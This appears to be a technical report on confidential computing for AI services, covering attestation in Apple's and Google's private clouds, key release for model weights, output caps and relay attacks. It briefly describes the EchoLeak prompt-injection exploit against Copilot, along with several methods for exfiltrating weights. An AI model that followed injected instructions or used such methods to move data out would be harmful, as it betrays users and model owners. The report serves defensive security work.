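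The evidence has to cover the server's encryption key, so that an attacker cannot substitute another. In *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype for Intel and NVIDIA hardware, each inference server creates a key pair when it starts and keeps the private half inside its confidential virtual machine. It gives the public half to the verifier along with its evidence. The verifier's signed result then contains

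H(verifier's random number ‖ server's public key).

Here H is the hash function SHA-512. The device stops if the key it received does not produce the same hash.

### A request through Private Cloud Compute

Apple's devices run small AI models locally and send harder tasks to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's account of the design, describes servers, called nodes, built with Apple's own chips. A separate security processor in each node, the Secure Enclave, protects the keys that decrypt requests. The node runs only code that Apple has signed, has no remote shell for administrators, and deletes each request after answering it. The Secure Enclave also generates new random keys for the node's storage at every restart, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

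To find out whether Apple's devices follow the published protocol, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on an iPhone and a Mac. Together with Apple's account of how devices choose nodes, their description gives these steps:

1. The device identifies itself to Apple's identity service.
2. The service signs a long-lived token, which shows that the device may use PCC.
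3. The device presents this token to a second service and asks for one-time tokens. It does so through a relay, run by another company, that hides its IP address.
4. The second service checks the long-lived token and signs a batch of one-time tokens.
5. The load balancer offers the device a subset of the nodes. The device checks their certificates and evidence.
6. The device encrypts the request and the long-lived token. It encrypts the key to this package separately for each node it has accepted, attaches a one-time token, and sends everything through the relay.
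7. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token and forwards the package to a node.
8. The node decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token and answers.

Both kinds of token use blind signatures, which let a service sign a token without seeing it. In the basic RSA version, the device multiplies its token m by rᵉ, where r is a random number and e is the service's public exponent. The service signs the product with its private exponent d:

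(m · rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ · r (mod N).

The device divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on m. The service received neither m nor mᵈ when it signed, so it cannot recognise the token when the device later uses it. Apple can therefore limit how much each device uses PCC without learning which device sent a request.

| Party | What it learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | which user and device want access | the requests, or which tokens it signed |
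| Relay | the device's IP address | the prompt and answer |
| Load balancer and gateway | routing details, such as the model needed | the user, the IP address and the prompt |
| Node | the prompt, the answer and the long-lived token | the user's account and IP address |

A prompt can of course identify its author, for example by including an email signature.

Dittmar and colleagues also tampered with the tokens and found that Apple's servers checked less than the documentation described. Tokens copied from one Mac worked on another, even when the one-time tokens did not match the long-lived token. A one-time token could be used two to five times. Nodes accepted a long-lived token whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros. These gaps weaken Apple's control over who uses the service, but they don't let anyone read a prompt.

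Another finding does affect privacy. The random-looking number in each one-time token is a hash of the long-lived token and a salt, so anyone who holds all three can tell which requests belong together. Only the node that handles a request receives all three. If compromised, that node could group the requests it received from one device, but it would still need a revealing prompt to identify the user. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

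### Public logs of permitted software

Apple's published source code contains the signature check that the nodes skipped. Outsiders therefore need to examine the software that the nodes actually run, and a device needs to verify that its node runs the software they examined.

Apple records the hash of every PCC release in a public transparency log and cannot remove an entry undetected. Devices send requests only to nodes whose measurements match an entry. If Apple wanted to show researchers a harmless release while approving a special one for a single target, it would have to list the special one publicly.

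Logging a release doesn't make it safe. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it, or when an update is available if that is sooner. Until then, outsiders may have only the hash. A release that copied prompts could run for weeks before anyone outside Apple could inspect it.

Inspection is also laborious because Apple publishes compiled programs but only part of the source code. Researchers can run the software in a simulated node on a Mac, but they cannot compile the source themselves and confirm that the result has the logged hash. *OpenPcc* requires builds to be reproducible in this way, because otherwise people who have read the source still have to trust whoever compiled it.

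### Steering one user to a chosen node

Suppose an attacker has physically compromised one node out of 10,000 without changing its evidence. If the load balancer picks nodes at random, each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching that node. A user who sends 20 requests a day sends 7,300 a year, and the chance that at least one of them reaches the compromised node is

1 − 0.9999⁷³⁰⁰ ≈ 52 per cent.

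The attacker would probably see at most one or two of this user's requests, without knowing whose they were. An attacker who could steer the user's requests to the node would see all 7,300.

PCC hides the user's identity from the load balancer, which makes it difficult to steer a particular user's requests to compromised nodes. Apple says an attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer to steer requests by IP address. The device also encrypts each request only for a subset of nodes, so a compromised node outside that subset cannot read a stolen copy. An attacker who controlled the load balancer could still offer compromised nodes to every user, but Apple says the load balancer's choices can be audited statistically, which should reveal the bias.

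The relay has to be independent for this to work. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says that Fastly and Cloudflare operate Apple's relay, and that if they colluded with Apple, they could identify a user and route them to a compromised node. It also mentions that a flaw in Meta's implementation of the same relay protocol, found by the security firm Trail of Bits, could have revealed users' identities.

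Timing can identify a user even if nobody colludes. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review of Google's comparable system, found that timing could unmask users of its relay under particular conditions. The reviewers rated the flaw hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many users makes it hard to match a request to a person. That defence is weaker if the attacker can choose when a request is sent. A phone that summarises incoming email may send a request whenever a message arrives, so an attacker could email the target repeatedly and look for requests that follow each message.

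### Where other services differ

Google's Private AI Compute also uses a third-party relay and anonymous tokens, but Google checks most of the evidence. According to Anderson and colleagues, the user's device has a built-in public key for Google's frontend server. Another Google service, Keystore, holds the matching private key and uses it only for a frontend with a valid authorisation. Borg Prime, which manages jobs across Google's network, issues this authorisation after checking the frontend's evidence.

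Anderson and colleagues at the security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days on the review, which Google commissioned. They concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee but not against Google as a whole, which could have Borg Prime authorise a modified frontend that copies prompts. They considered this power unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the prompts and could always build in a way to extract them. This is true of the chips, but a secretly modified frontend is avoidable. If users' devices checked the frontend's measurements against a public log, as Apple's devices do with nodes, Google would have to list the modified software there.

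Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a public ledger that contains only hashes of the server programs, so outsiders can see that a program existed but cannot examine it. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in future releases.

Meta's Private Processing handles AI requests from WhatsApp in confidential virtual machines. The relay protocol's encryption ends at Meta's gateway. The device therefore adds an inner layer of encryption with a key it shares with the attested machine, according to sysdesign-wiki, a collection of system design notes that summarises Meta's description. The gateway removes the outer layer but cannot read the prompt.

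Alibaba Cloud sells a service with the same layering, called Confidential MaaS ("model as a service"). *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with a simpler layout in which the gateway passes the user's encrypted connection through to the protected machine, which avoids encrypting the data twice. A gateway that ends the outer connection can manage traffic more flexibly, but the service then depends on the inner layer for secrecy.

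*OpenPcc* criticises Apple's original PCC because Apple makes the chips, certifies them and runs the service. In 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would instead run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs together with Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker who stole one vendor's keys would still lack valid evidence from another. Apple also keeps an append-only, verifiable ledger of all the Google hardware used, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

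| System | Main chips | Who checks the server's evidence | Software open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCC in Apple's data centres | Apple | the user's device | compiled programs and some source code |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Intel, NVIDIA, Google | the user's device | compiled programs, promised |
| Private AI Compute | AMD, Google | Google | hashes; auditors see more |
| *OpenPcc* | Intel, NVIDIA | Intel's verifier; the device checks the result | full source, with reproducible builds |

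Among AI laboratories, Anthropic has published the design described at the start of this report, but in June 2026 *OpenPcc* found no source code or programs for it.

### Evidence for the processor and the accelerator

A quote from an Intel or AMD processor does not prove that the attached GPU is genuine or protects its memory, so the user's device needs composite evidence, which covers both chips. *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, a test by the security firm CENSUS of Google Cloud machines with H100 GPUs, checked the processor through Intel's attestation service and the GPU through NVIDIA's. In *OpenPcc*, the server instead sends both pieces of evidence to Intel's service, which returns one signed result. The device then checks, among other things, that the GPU is the expected type, started securely, has debugging disabled and runs the expected firmware.

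The processor and GPU must also be in the same computer, because a dishonest operator could pair a genuine processor with evidence from a GPU in another one. On a protected Intel and NVIDIA server, the virtual machine and the GPU set up an encrypted session, so the operator cannot read the data that passes between them. The software in the virtual machine must verify that this session is with the GPU that supplied the evidence. A device can rely on that verification only if it has also checked the software.

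Here the *OpenPcc* prototype seems to fall short of its design. According to its security analysis, a device will detect a modified inference program that logs prompts. But the prototype's list of checks includes only one software measurement of the virtual machine, the hash of its firmware. To detect such a program, a device would also have to check the measurements of the kernel and the inference program, which load after the firmware. The prototype's policy also accepts processors with out-of-date security versions, which a strict policy for sensitive prompts should reject.

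Large models create a further difficulty because they run across many accelerators, often in several servers, and each accelerator handles intermediate results that can be as sensitive as the prompt. *OpenPcc* cites earlier work that reconstructed prompts from the attention data a server stores while generating an answer.

Existing systems use transitive trust, in which the device checks the first server and that server checks the next. If the device checked every machine itself, it would need to know in advance which machines would take part. In Google's system, the frontend accepts only servers that Borg Prime has authorised, including those with TPUs, Google's own accelerators. The current PCC security guide also has a chapter on transitive trust, according to a copy of its contents recorded by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' documents. PCC nodes validate other nodes' evidence on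 behalf of the user's device.

With transitive trust, the first server's policy replaces the device's. Suppose a device requires an affirming hardware grade, while the first server also accepts warnings. The prompt could then reach a server that the device would have rejected for a known firmware flaw. The device can prevent this if the policy is part of the first server's measured software and the public log covers it. If an administrator can change the policy while the server is running, startup measurements will not reveal the change.

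### Measured costs

*OpenPcc* reports measurements of Llama-3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on one NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory and an Intel Xeon processor. It compares them with measurements of the same service on the same hardware without memory protection, attestation or prompt encryption. The tests covered 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests.

| Measure | Extra cost with protection |
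|---|---|
| Time until the first token, median of the 16 combinations | 6.73% |
| Time until the first token, 32-token prompt, one request at a time | 28.9% |
| Time until the first token, 1,024-token prompts, 64 requests at a time | under 1% |
| Speed of generating the remaining tokens, median | 3.78% slower |

The relative overhead falls as the GPU has more work to do, because some of the added steps take about the same time for any request. For the same reason, a larger model should lose a smaller share of its speed on similar hardware. However, running it on several GPUs adds traffic between them, and a test with one GPU cannot measure the overhead of protecting that traffic.

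Attestation itself took about 2 seconds, or 3.3 seconds on the first attempt. This would be a long wait before every answer, so the gateway stores the signed result and gives it to many users. If N requests share one result, the average cost per request is

2,032/N + 1.53 milliseconds,

where the second term is the time the device needs to check the result. At the measured speed of 88 tokens per second, one stream of 128-token answers makes about 206 requests in five minutes, the lifetime of a result. The average cost is then about 11 milliseconds. A longer lifetime would save little more, and users would be relying on older evidence.

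Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, measured a service that runs a small model without a GPU. Both the user and the owner of a private model add-on check the server before sending it their secrets. The service was 0.94 per cent slower than running the same model directly. Both versions ran inside the same TDX virtual machine, so this figure excludes any slowdown from TDX's own memory encryption. The cloud provider's processor reported an out-of-date security version, and Li and colleagues had to relax their policy to run the experiment. This suggests that strict policies may exclude machines that customers can rent.

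A second layer of encryption adds little delay to a short prompt but can noticeably slow a large upload, such as a video. Gu and colleagues built a system that ties attestation to the ordinary encrypted connection, so it needs no second layer. For 64-megabyte requests, it took 44 to 82 per cent less time than Alibaba's method, depending on the user's operating system.

### Gateways that read the prompt

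Some services read the prompt to choose a model, so that they can send easy questions to a cheaper one. A gateway that cannot decrypt the prompt cannot do this. Instead, the device can choose the model and put its choice outside the encrypted prompt, as PCC does with its routing details. This shows the gateway which model the user needs, and the name of a specialised medical or legal model could reveal the subject of the prompt.

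The service can also run the gateway in a TEE and let it read the prompt there. Phala, a confidential cloud provider, runs its gateway in an Intel TDX virtual machine so that the operator can't get the connection's keys. In Google's system, protected servers behind the frontend choose an accelerator and screen the answers for policy violations. Every such server adds software that could leak prompts, so the device needs assurance about each one.

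An attested gateway protects prompts much less if it forwards them to ordinary servers. OpenGradient's *Private Inference* describes a gateway in a TEE that forwards requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The model provider doesn't learn the user's IP address, but it can read the request. A user who checked only the gateway's attestation might wrongly conclude that nobody else could read the prompt.

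### Agents that call outside tools

An AI agent may search the web, query a database or send an email. Forough and colleagues place such tools outside the agent's protected area, or only partly inside it. If an attested agent uses an ordinary search engine to answer a user's question about whether two medicines interact, the search company learns which medicines the user is asking about, even though the attestation evidence from the agent's server is entirely valid.

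A tool's reply can also be dangerous, because it may contain instructions that the agent follows. Forough and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. Running Copilot in a TEE would not have prevented this, because the approved software would have sent the data.

The PCC guide now covers agents that call tools and an agent that keeps limited state between requests. It also lists private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching a record from an outside server without revealing which record was fetched. This method suits lookups in a fixed database but doesn't help with a tool that must process the contents of the request, such as a booking service, so the agent needs a policy on what it may send and to whom.

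### Logs outside the protected area

Engineers need logs to find faults, and they usually read them on ordinary machines. PCC nodes have no general logging and can export only record types that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance, so a new error message containing a prompt should not leave the node.

Google filters its logs instead. Its software marks any processing that involves user data and removes all variable text from the resulting log messages. Google told Anderson and colleagues that it could not rule out bugs in this filter, although automated tests look for them. The reviewers watched over a shared screen as Google's staff crashed three server programs, none of which saved its memory to a file. Developers could still read the programs' error output, and the reviewers had to rely on Google's assurance that it never contains user data. Apple's approach is safer because if developers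 overlook a case, Apple's system logs nothing, whereas Google's may leak user data.

A gateway that logs encrypted requests also creates a risk that someone will decrypt them later. In *OpenPcc*, each server keeps one key pair until it restarts, so anyone who obtained the private key could decrypt every recorded request sent to that server since it last started. With frequent restarts, a stolen key would expose fewer requests, but the recordings would still be vulnerable to a quantum computer able to break *OpenPcc*'s elliptic-curve key exchange.

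### When no attested server is free

Suppose a service's attested servers can handle 1,000 requests per second and demand rises to 1,200. If the service sends the excess to ordinary servers, one request in six loses its protection. An attacker could also cause this by overloading the attested servers or disabling some of them.

The load balancer cannot make this switch alone, because an ordinary server lacks the key to decrypt the prompt. The user's device would have to encrypt the prompt again for the new server, so a fallback is possible only if the device's software allows it. Apple's devices do not send data to a PCC node whose certificate they cannot validate. When Dittmar and colleagues made a Mac use expired tokens, the request failed and the Mac reported that the service was unavailable instead of sending the request another way. They did not test a shortage of nodes.

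For sensitive prompts, the device should wait, use a smaller local model or ask the user before it tries a less protected service. Server attestation cannot prove that the app follows this rule, so the user has to trust the app. Anderson and colleagues' review of Google's system did not cover the phone apps that use it.

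## Releasing model weights only to attested machines

A user's device can refuse to send a prompt to a server it has not checked. Model owners can protect weights with a similar check. They store and send the weights encrypted, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation evidence satisfies the owner's policy.

### From encrypted file to running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a reference design for this. It allows for envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a second key, which stays in the key service, encrypts the data key. The weights may fill a terabyte, but the data key is typically only 32 bytes long. The release then works as follows:

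1. The model owner puts the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key in storage, which can be ordinary cloud storage.
2. An inference server starts the approved loader inside a TEE and copies the encrypted weights into it.
3. The loader creates a temporary key pair. The public half goes into the evidence that the hardware signs.
4. The loader opens an encrypted connection to the key service and sends the evidence and the encrypted data key.
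5. The key service checks the evidence. If the server passes, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the loader's temporary public key, and sends it back.
6. The loader recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the key service relies on a separate verifier for the judgement in step 5. The verifier can pass the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's own attestation service. If the server passes, the key service gives it a token, which the server uses to request the key it needs.

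The network path matters little in this arrangement because the private key needed to decrypt the weights exists only in the loader's memory. A hostile router can block the transfer or copy the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key, but it cannot decrypt them. The same limits apply to the storage administrator and to the server's own operating system, which relays all the loader's messages. Someone who records the transfer could still decrypt it years later with a quantum computer, so the delivery of the key needs post-quantum protection.

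The loader also has to verify the key service's identity. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could manipulate the exchange if the loader fails to validate the service's certificate. An impostor could not read the real data key, but it could supply a different model with a matching key. Users would then send their prompts to a model the attacker chose.

### Who can change the policy

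Anyone who can edit the key service's policy can obtain the weights without attacking the TEE that protects the loader. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example, an attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage and the corresponding key in Amazon's key service, then adds a rule that lets the attacker decrypt the weights with that key.

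The paper compares three places for the key service:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | may already support checks on evidence | the provider, or whoever takes over the owner's account, can have the weights decrypted |
| A server that the model owner runs | nobody can change the policy through the cloud account | the owner has to build a secure service that checks evidence correctly, and connect to it over an outside network |
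| Inside the TEE | the key never leaves protected memory | the owner still has to build it, and some TEEs have no lasting storage for keys |

The first option is the most convenient, but it gives control of the key to one of the parties the system is supposed to exclude. The third is the strongest in theory. But without persistent storage, the key service has to run continuously and keep its keys in encrypted memory, so a power cut could destroy a key that has no second copy.

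Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption, wherever the service runs. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the service offline until a server needs to load the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends that at least two people approve any change to code this sensitive, with no way to bypass the rule.

Owners also have to remove outdated software from the approved list. If the owner replaces a flawed loader but leaves its hash on the list, an attacker can start the old version, exploit the flaw and receive the key. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because both the evidence and the software are genuine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

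### Building a loader that three parties can trust

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the system into three components: the inference service that runs the model, the procedure that encrypts the weights beforehand, and the environment in which developers write and build the loader. An attacker who controls the build environment can add code that steals the weights once the loader decrypts them.

The loader contains no secrets. Its image is usually unencrypted, and anyone who obtains it can reverse-engineer it. The paper therefore recommends a general-purpose loader that can load many models and seldom changes. It should contain as little outside code as possible and communicate through a single predefined channel.

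All three parties should be able to read the source code, but they also need to know that the running program matches it. A model owner who compiles the loader could hide code that leaks the user's prompts, and a cloud provider who compiles it could hide code that leaks the owner's weights. Reproducible builds, which *OpenPcc* also requires, solve this if every stage is reproducible, including the packaging of the program into an image. If some stage isn't, the parties can analyse the compiled program against the source, or use a build that an outside group has checked.

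The paper separates systemic risks, which come with the technology, from introduced risks, which the system's builders create:

| Systemic risks | Introduced risks |
|---|---|
| flaws in the TEE, the hypervisor or the accelerator | a loader that can run in debugging mode |
| components that someone tampered with before delivery | bugs in the code that reads prompts or weights |
| broken cryptography | a key policy that admits too many machines or people |
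| stolen attestation keys | a compromised build machine |

Model owners can do little about systemic risks except install patches quickly, though the paper cites RAND's advice that owners of the most sensitive models should look for unknown flaws themselves. Model owners can reduce introduced risks through their own design and testing.

The size of the weights introduces an unusual risk. AES-GCM, a common way of using the AES cipher, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so the owner has to split a terabyte of weights into at least 15 parts. Each part needs a different starting value. If the software repeats one with the same key, it can reveal information about the weights even if nobody has stolen the key.

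### Proprietary models on a customer's machines

A hospital may want to use a proprietary model without sending patient records to an outside cloud, but the model's owner may be unwilling to hand over the weights. For this situation, NVIDIA offers reference designs in which the model runs on the customer's own hardware.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers the design for virtual machines and divides control among several parties. The model provider chooses the approved software and the conditions for releasing the key. The customer decides which data enters and where answers and logs go. The platform operator starts and runs the machines but should never see the weights or the key. A key-release authority holds the reference values, applies the policy and keeps the audit records. By default, it has no administrative access to the machines.

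The design aims to stop a host administrator from reading the model's memory and a thief from copying unencrypted weights from a disk. It explicitly leaves out:

- malicious software in the image that the model provider supplies
- flaws in the inference code
- an application that logs prompts
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service
- side channels, which are indirect clues to the data such as timing or power use
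- physical attack
- denial of service, since the operator can always switch the machine off

NVIDIA's page of the same title for Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of software containers, has the same exclusions.

The exclusions put different parties at risk. A malicious image mainly threatens the customer, because it could send the customer's prompts elsewhere, though the customer can limit the damage by controlling the image's network access. Physical attack mainly threatens the model owner, because the customer has access to the hardware. In its architecture article, NVIDIA states that model providers need cryptographic guarantees that nobody can extract their models, and that confidential computing provides this assurance. The article does not list physical attack among its exclusions. The threat model supports only the narrower claim that the customer's administrators cannot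 extract the weights with ordinary software tools.

### Where the recommendation came from

RAND's 2024 report made confidential computing part of the standard advice on protecting weights. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 32 experts. The report defines five security levels according to which attackers a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs, and attacks that target nobody in particular |
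| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state-backed groups |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Confidential computing first appears at SL4, with three conditions. The TEE must resist physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and never leave it. The TEE may run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but the model's answers.

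The second condition goes further than the six-step release described above, in which the key comes from outside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this condition effectively requires a key service inside the TEE. RAND noted in 2024 that GPUs did not meet the first condition, and NVIDIA's threat model still excludes physical attack. A company that adopts NVIDIA's design as published therefore does not meet RAND's terms for SL4.

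The experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing is strategically important, although RAND judged it not yet ready for production. SL4 also calls for four independent layers of security, each of which should hold if all the others fail, so RAND does not expect a TEE to provide all the protection.

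In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues turned the highest security level, SL5, into draft requirements. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

To defend against such an adversary, the task force wants accelerators that isolate their own memory without relying on the CPU. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a TEE in the CPU for this isolation. The task force also wants tamper protection around the accelerator's computing cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted, and not only around the component that stores its keys. Chip makers take years to add such features, so the task force urges AI companies to approach chip makers while designs can still change.

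### A fourth place and how experts reached it

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., July 2026), an agenda for the whole field, ranks confidential computing fourth in importance. The researchers drew up a list of 60 possible projects with the help of five interviews, and 14 people from industry, government and civil society added more at a workshop. The participants scored each project from 1 to 5. The researchers then converted the scores to a steeper scale, which they thought matched the wording of the scoring guide more closely, and averaged the results.

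| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Confidential computing averaged 42.73, and participants disagreed about it less than about any other project in the top ten. But a single vote can change the ranking on this scale. For example, four fives and seven fours average 42.73. Raising one of those fours to a five would have put the project first, and lowering one of the fives to a four would have put it ninth. The scores are good evidence that this group thought the project important, but they don't establish its exact rank reliably.

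Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts. They combined the figures as

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

Confidential computing scored 0.02, the lowest of the 20 projects with published figures. The formula penalises work that is difficult and that many organisations already do. A funder looking for a neglected problem might reasonably look elsewhere because of this score, but it is not a reason for a model owner to do without the technology.

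The recommendations are less independent than their number suggests, because staff of Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) helped write RAND's report, the paper with Anthropic and the 2026 agenda. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit from several of their recommendations, mostly those on testing and audits. The outside experts' views are better evidence, though the experts for the 2026 agenda were recruited partly through professional networks.

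### Who can touch the hardware

The value of releasing keys only to attested machines depends heavily on where those machines are. A model owner might run the same model in its own data centre, in a large cloud, or on the premises of a customer or foreign operator.

| | Owner's data centre | Large cloud | Customer's or foreign operator's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has physical access | the owner's staff | the provider's staff | the operator's staff, and possibly its government |
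| What attestation adds | protection from the owner's own administrators and from intruders | the same protection against the provider's administrators | often the owner's only technical control over the machine |
| Main remaining danger | insiders who control the key policy | a key service under the provider's control; physical access | physical attack at leisure |

When a model owner uses its own data centre, it writes the loader, sets the policy and runs the servers. Attestation helps if different people do these jobs, so that a server administrator cannot approve a modified loader. If one team does all three, a rogue member can change the policy instead of attacking the server.

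A large cloud provider has physical access to thousands of machines, but it also has guarded buildings and a reputation to lose. With such a provider, attestation stops a large number of administrators from being able to read the weights. RAND suspects that standard cloud service cannot provide the physical separation that SL4 requires, which includes at least a separate room for the model owner's hardware, though a more specialised arrangement might.

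On a customer's premises, the operator may have a motive to steal the weights and unlimited time alone with the machine. Researchers have attacked the connection between processor and memory with cheap equipment, and an operator who extracts an attestation key can forge evidence. If the premises are in a foreign country, its government may also be able to order the operator to cooperate. The owner has the fewest other controls in these places, so attestation contributes most there, but it is also most open to attack.

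NVIDIA's design may be an acceptable risk for a model whose theft would cost its owner some revenue, especially with a contract and regular inspections. Relying on it would be unwise for a model that could help build weapons. Gekker and colleagues describe a possible remedy called a secure weight module, a single tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation, with no general-purpose software. It ranked eighth in their survey. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance against states, and think the complete device is probably several years from production.

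### Routes that avoid the check

According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights. Releasing weights only to attested machines blocks just some of these attacks.

Approved code may have flaws. A carefully malformed prompt could exploit a bug in the loader and make it run the attacker's instructions while the decrypted weights are in its memory. Thiergart and colleagues also warn of attacks that combine individually harmless operations. For example, an accelerator might be allowed to copy data between two areas of memory and to send the contents of one of them out as an answer. An attacker who can choose the order of operations could copy the weights into the outgoing area and then send them out. The task force suggests hardware that checks the sequence of operations, or larger pre-approved operations whose steps nobody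 can rearrange.

The key service does not protect any unencrypted copies of the weights kept elsewhere, such as a forgotten backup, and a thief will look for the least protected copy. Weights normally exist unencrypted before the owner prepares them for release, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude training and backups from their design. The owner can destroy the unencrypted copies afterwards, but then loses a convenient copy for research. The owner can also do the final training inside a TEE.

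An attacker can also imitate the model through distillation, which means sending it many questions and training another model on the replies. This doesn't copy the weights, but it can reproduce much of what makes them valuable. Gekker and colleagues regard distillation as an open problem even for a secure weight module. Confidential inference can make it harder to detect. RAND recommends monitoring prompts for signs of distillation, but a fully private service hides prompts from the model owner, so any monitoring has to run inside the TEE as part of the approved code.

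Competitors who learn how to train a similar model may not need the weights. A key service can't protect all of these training methods, because a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out.

### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are much larger than passwords or emails, which gives defenders an advantage. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that capping all data leaving the inference servers might stop a theft even if the attacker controlled every server. A cap doesn't depend on a bug-free loader, so it could compensate for one of attestation's main weaknesses.

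*Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes preliminary limits that Anthropic has placed on outgoing traffic. These limits help the company's security systems notice and block unusual transfers. Anthropic expected them to become much tighter over time.

RAND's SL4 would cap a protected site's total output at a small share of the weights' size, for example 5 per cent a year, and enforce the cap in hardware. For a terabyte of weights, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes per second. At four bytes per token, the site could send about 400 tokens per second, enough for five users who each receive 80. RAND also advises owners to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, because a thief could store each number less precisely or take only part of the model. The cap would then fall to 40 tokens per second, half of what one of those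 users receives.

Such a limit could suit a small research team but not a popular chatbot. If ten million people each received 1,000 tokens a day, the output would total 40 gigabytes daily and reach the whole terabyte in 25 days. Redwood Research's proposal assumes that normal output and the weights are of comparable size. Its proponents say in the discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that they think this is reasonably likely for a company's most capable model. Some of RAND's experts considered output limits extremely useful and practical, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

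A looser cap still slows a thief down. In the same discussion, a reader considers an attacker who hides 128 bytes of a 0.64-terabyte model in each user session. The theft would take more than 40 years at 10 million sessions a month, but less than six months at a billion. RAND's tenfold discount would shorten the latter figure to a little over two weeks. A cap therefore protects the busiest services least, and they have to combine it with monitoring that can detect data hidden in answers.

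Thiergart and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty because they want to protect models that a company uses only internally, to automate its own AI research on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in isolated enclaves, each within a single building, and hardware would cap how much data could leave. To stay under the cap, the enclave could remove the model's intermediate reasoning and send out only its conclusions. Staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

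A cap on outgoing data does not protect the 32-byte data key, which fits in a single packet. If the encrypted weights are in ordinary cloud storage, a thief can copy them without hitting the cap, then break into the loader and send out the key. The cap helps only if the owner keeps the encrypted copies behind it too.

The owner also has to control the network connection. In its own data centre, it can install the hardware itself, and it may be able to negotiate a similar arrangement with a cloud provider. On a customer's premises, the customer controls the cables. The approved loader could limit its own output there, but an attacker who took over the loader could switch the limit off.

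## Evidence relayed from another machine

If the protocol doesn't tie the evidence to the connection, a compromised machine can pass off a healthy server's evidence as its own. A model owner's key service could then check the healthy server but send the key to the compromised machine.

### Relay and diversion

Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, an unfinished IETF draft, defines two attacks of this kind. In a relay attack, the attacker forwards an attestation request to a genuine attester and presents the resulting evidence as its own. If the evidence covers only a random number from the client, the attack on a user's device goes like this:

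1. The device connects to what it takes for the attested server. The attacker answers, and the device sends a random number.
2. The attacker forwards the number to the genuine server.
3. The genuine server's hardware signs evidence that includes the number.
4. The attacker passes this evidence to the device.
5. The device finds nothing wrong and sends its prompt, encrypted with keys that the attacker holds.

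The attacker can then forward the prompt to the genuine server and return the real answer, so the user notices nothing.

In a diversion attack, the attacker has extracted the attestation key of some machine, anywhere in the world, and redirects a connection to it that the client meant for a particular provider:

1. The device opens a connection to the provider's server.
2. The attacker, who controls part of the network, redirects the connection to the compromised machine.
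3. The attacker creates a channel key there and uses the stolen attestation key to sign evidence that covers the channel key and lists the approved software.
4. The device accepts the evidence, because it comes from a genuine chip and matches the connection.
5. The device sends its prompt, and the attacker reads it.

Tying evidence to the connection stops a relay but not a diversion, because in a diversion the machine that supplies the evidence also receives the data. To stop a diversion, the client needs to check separately whose machine it has reached.

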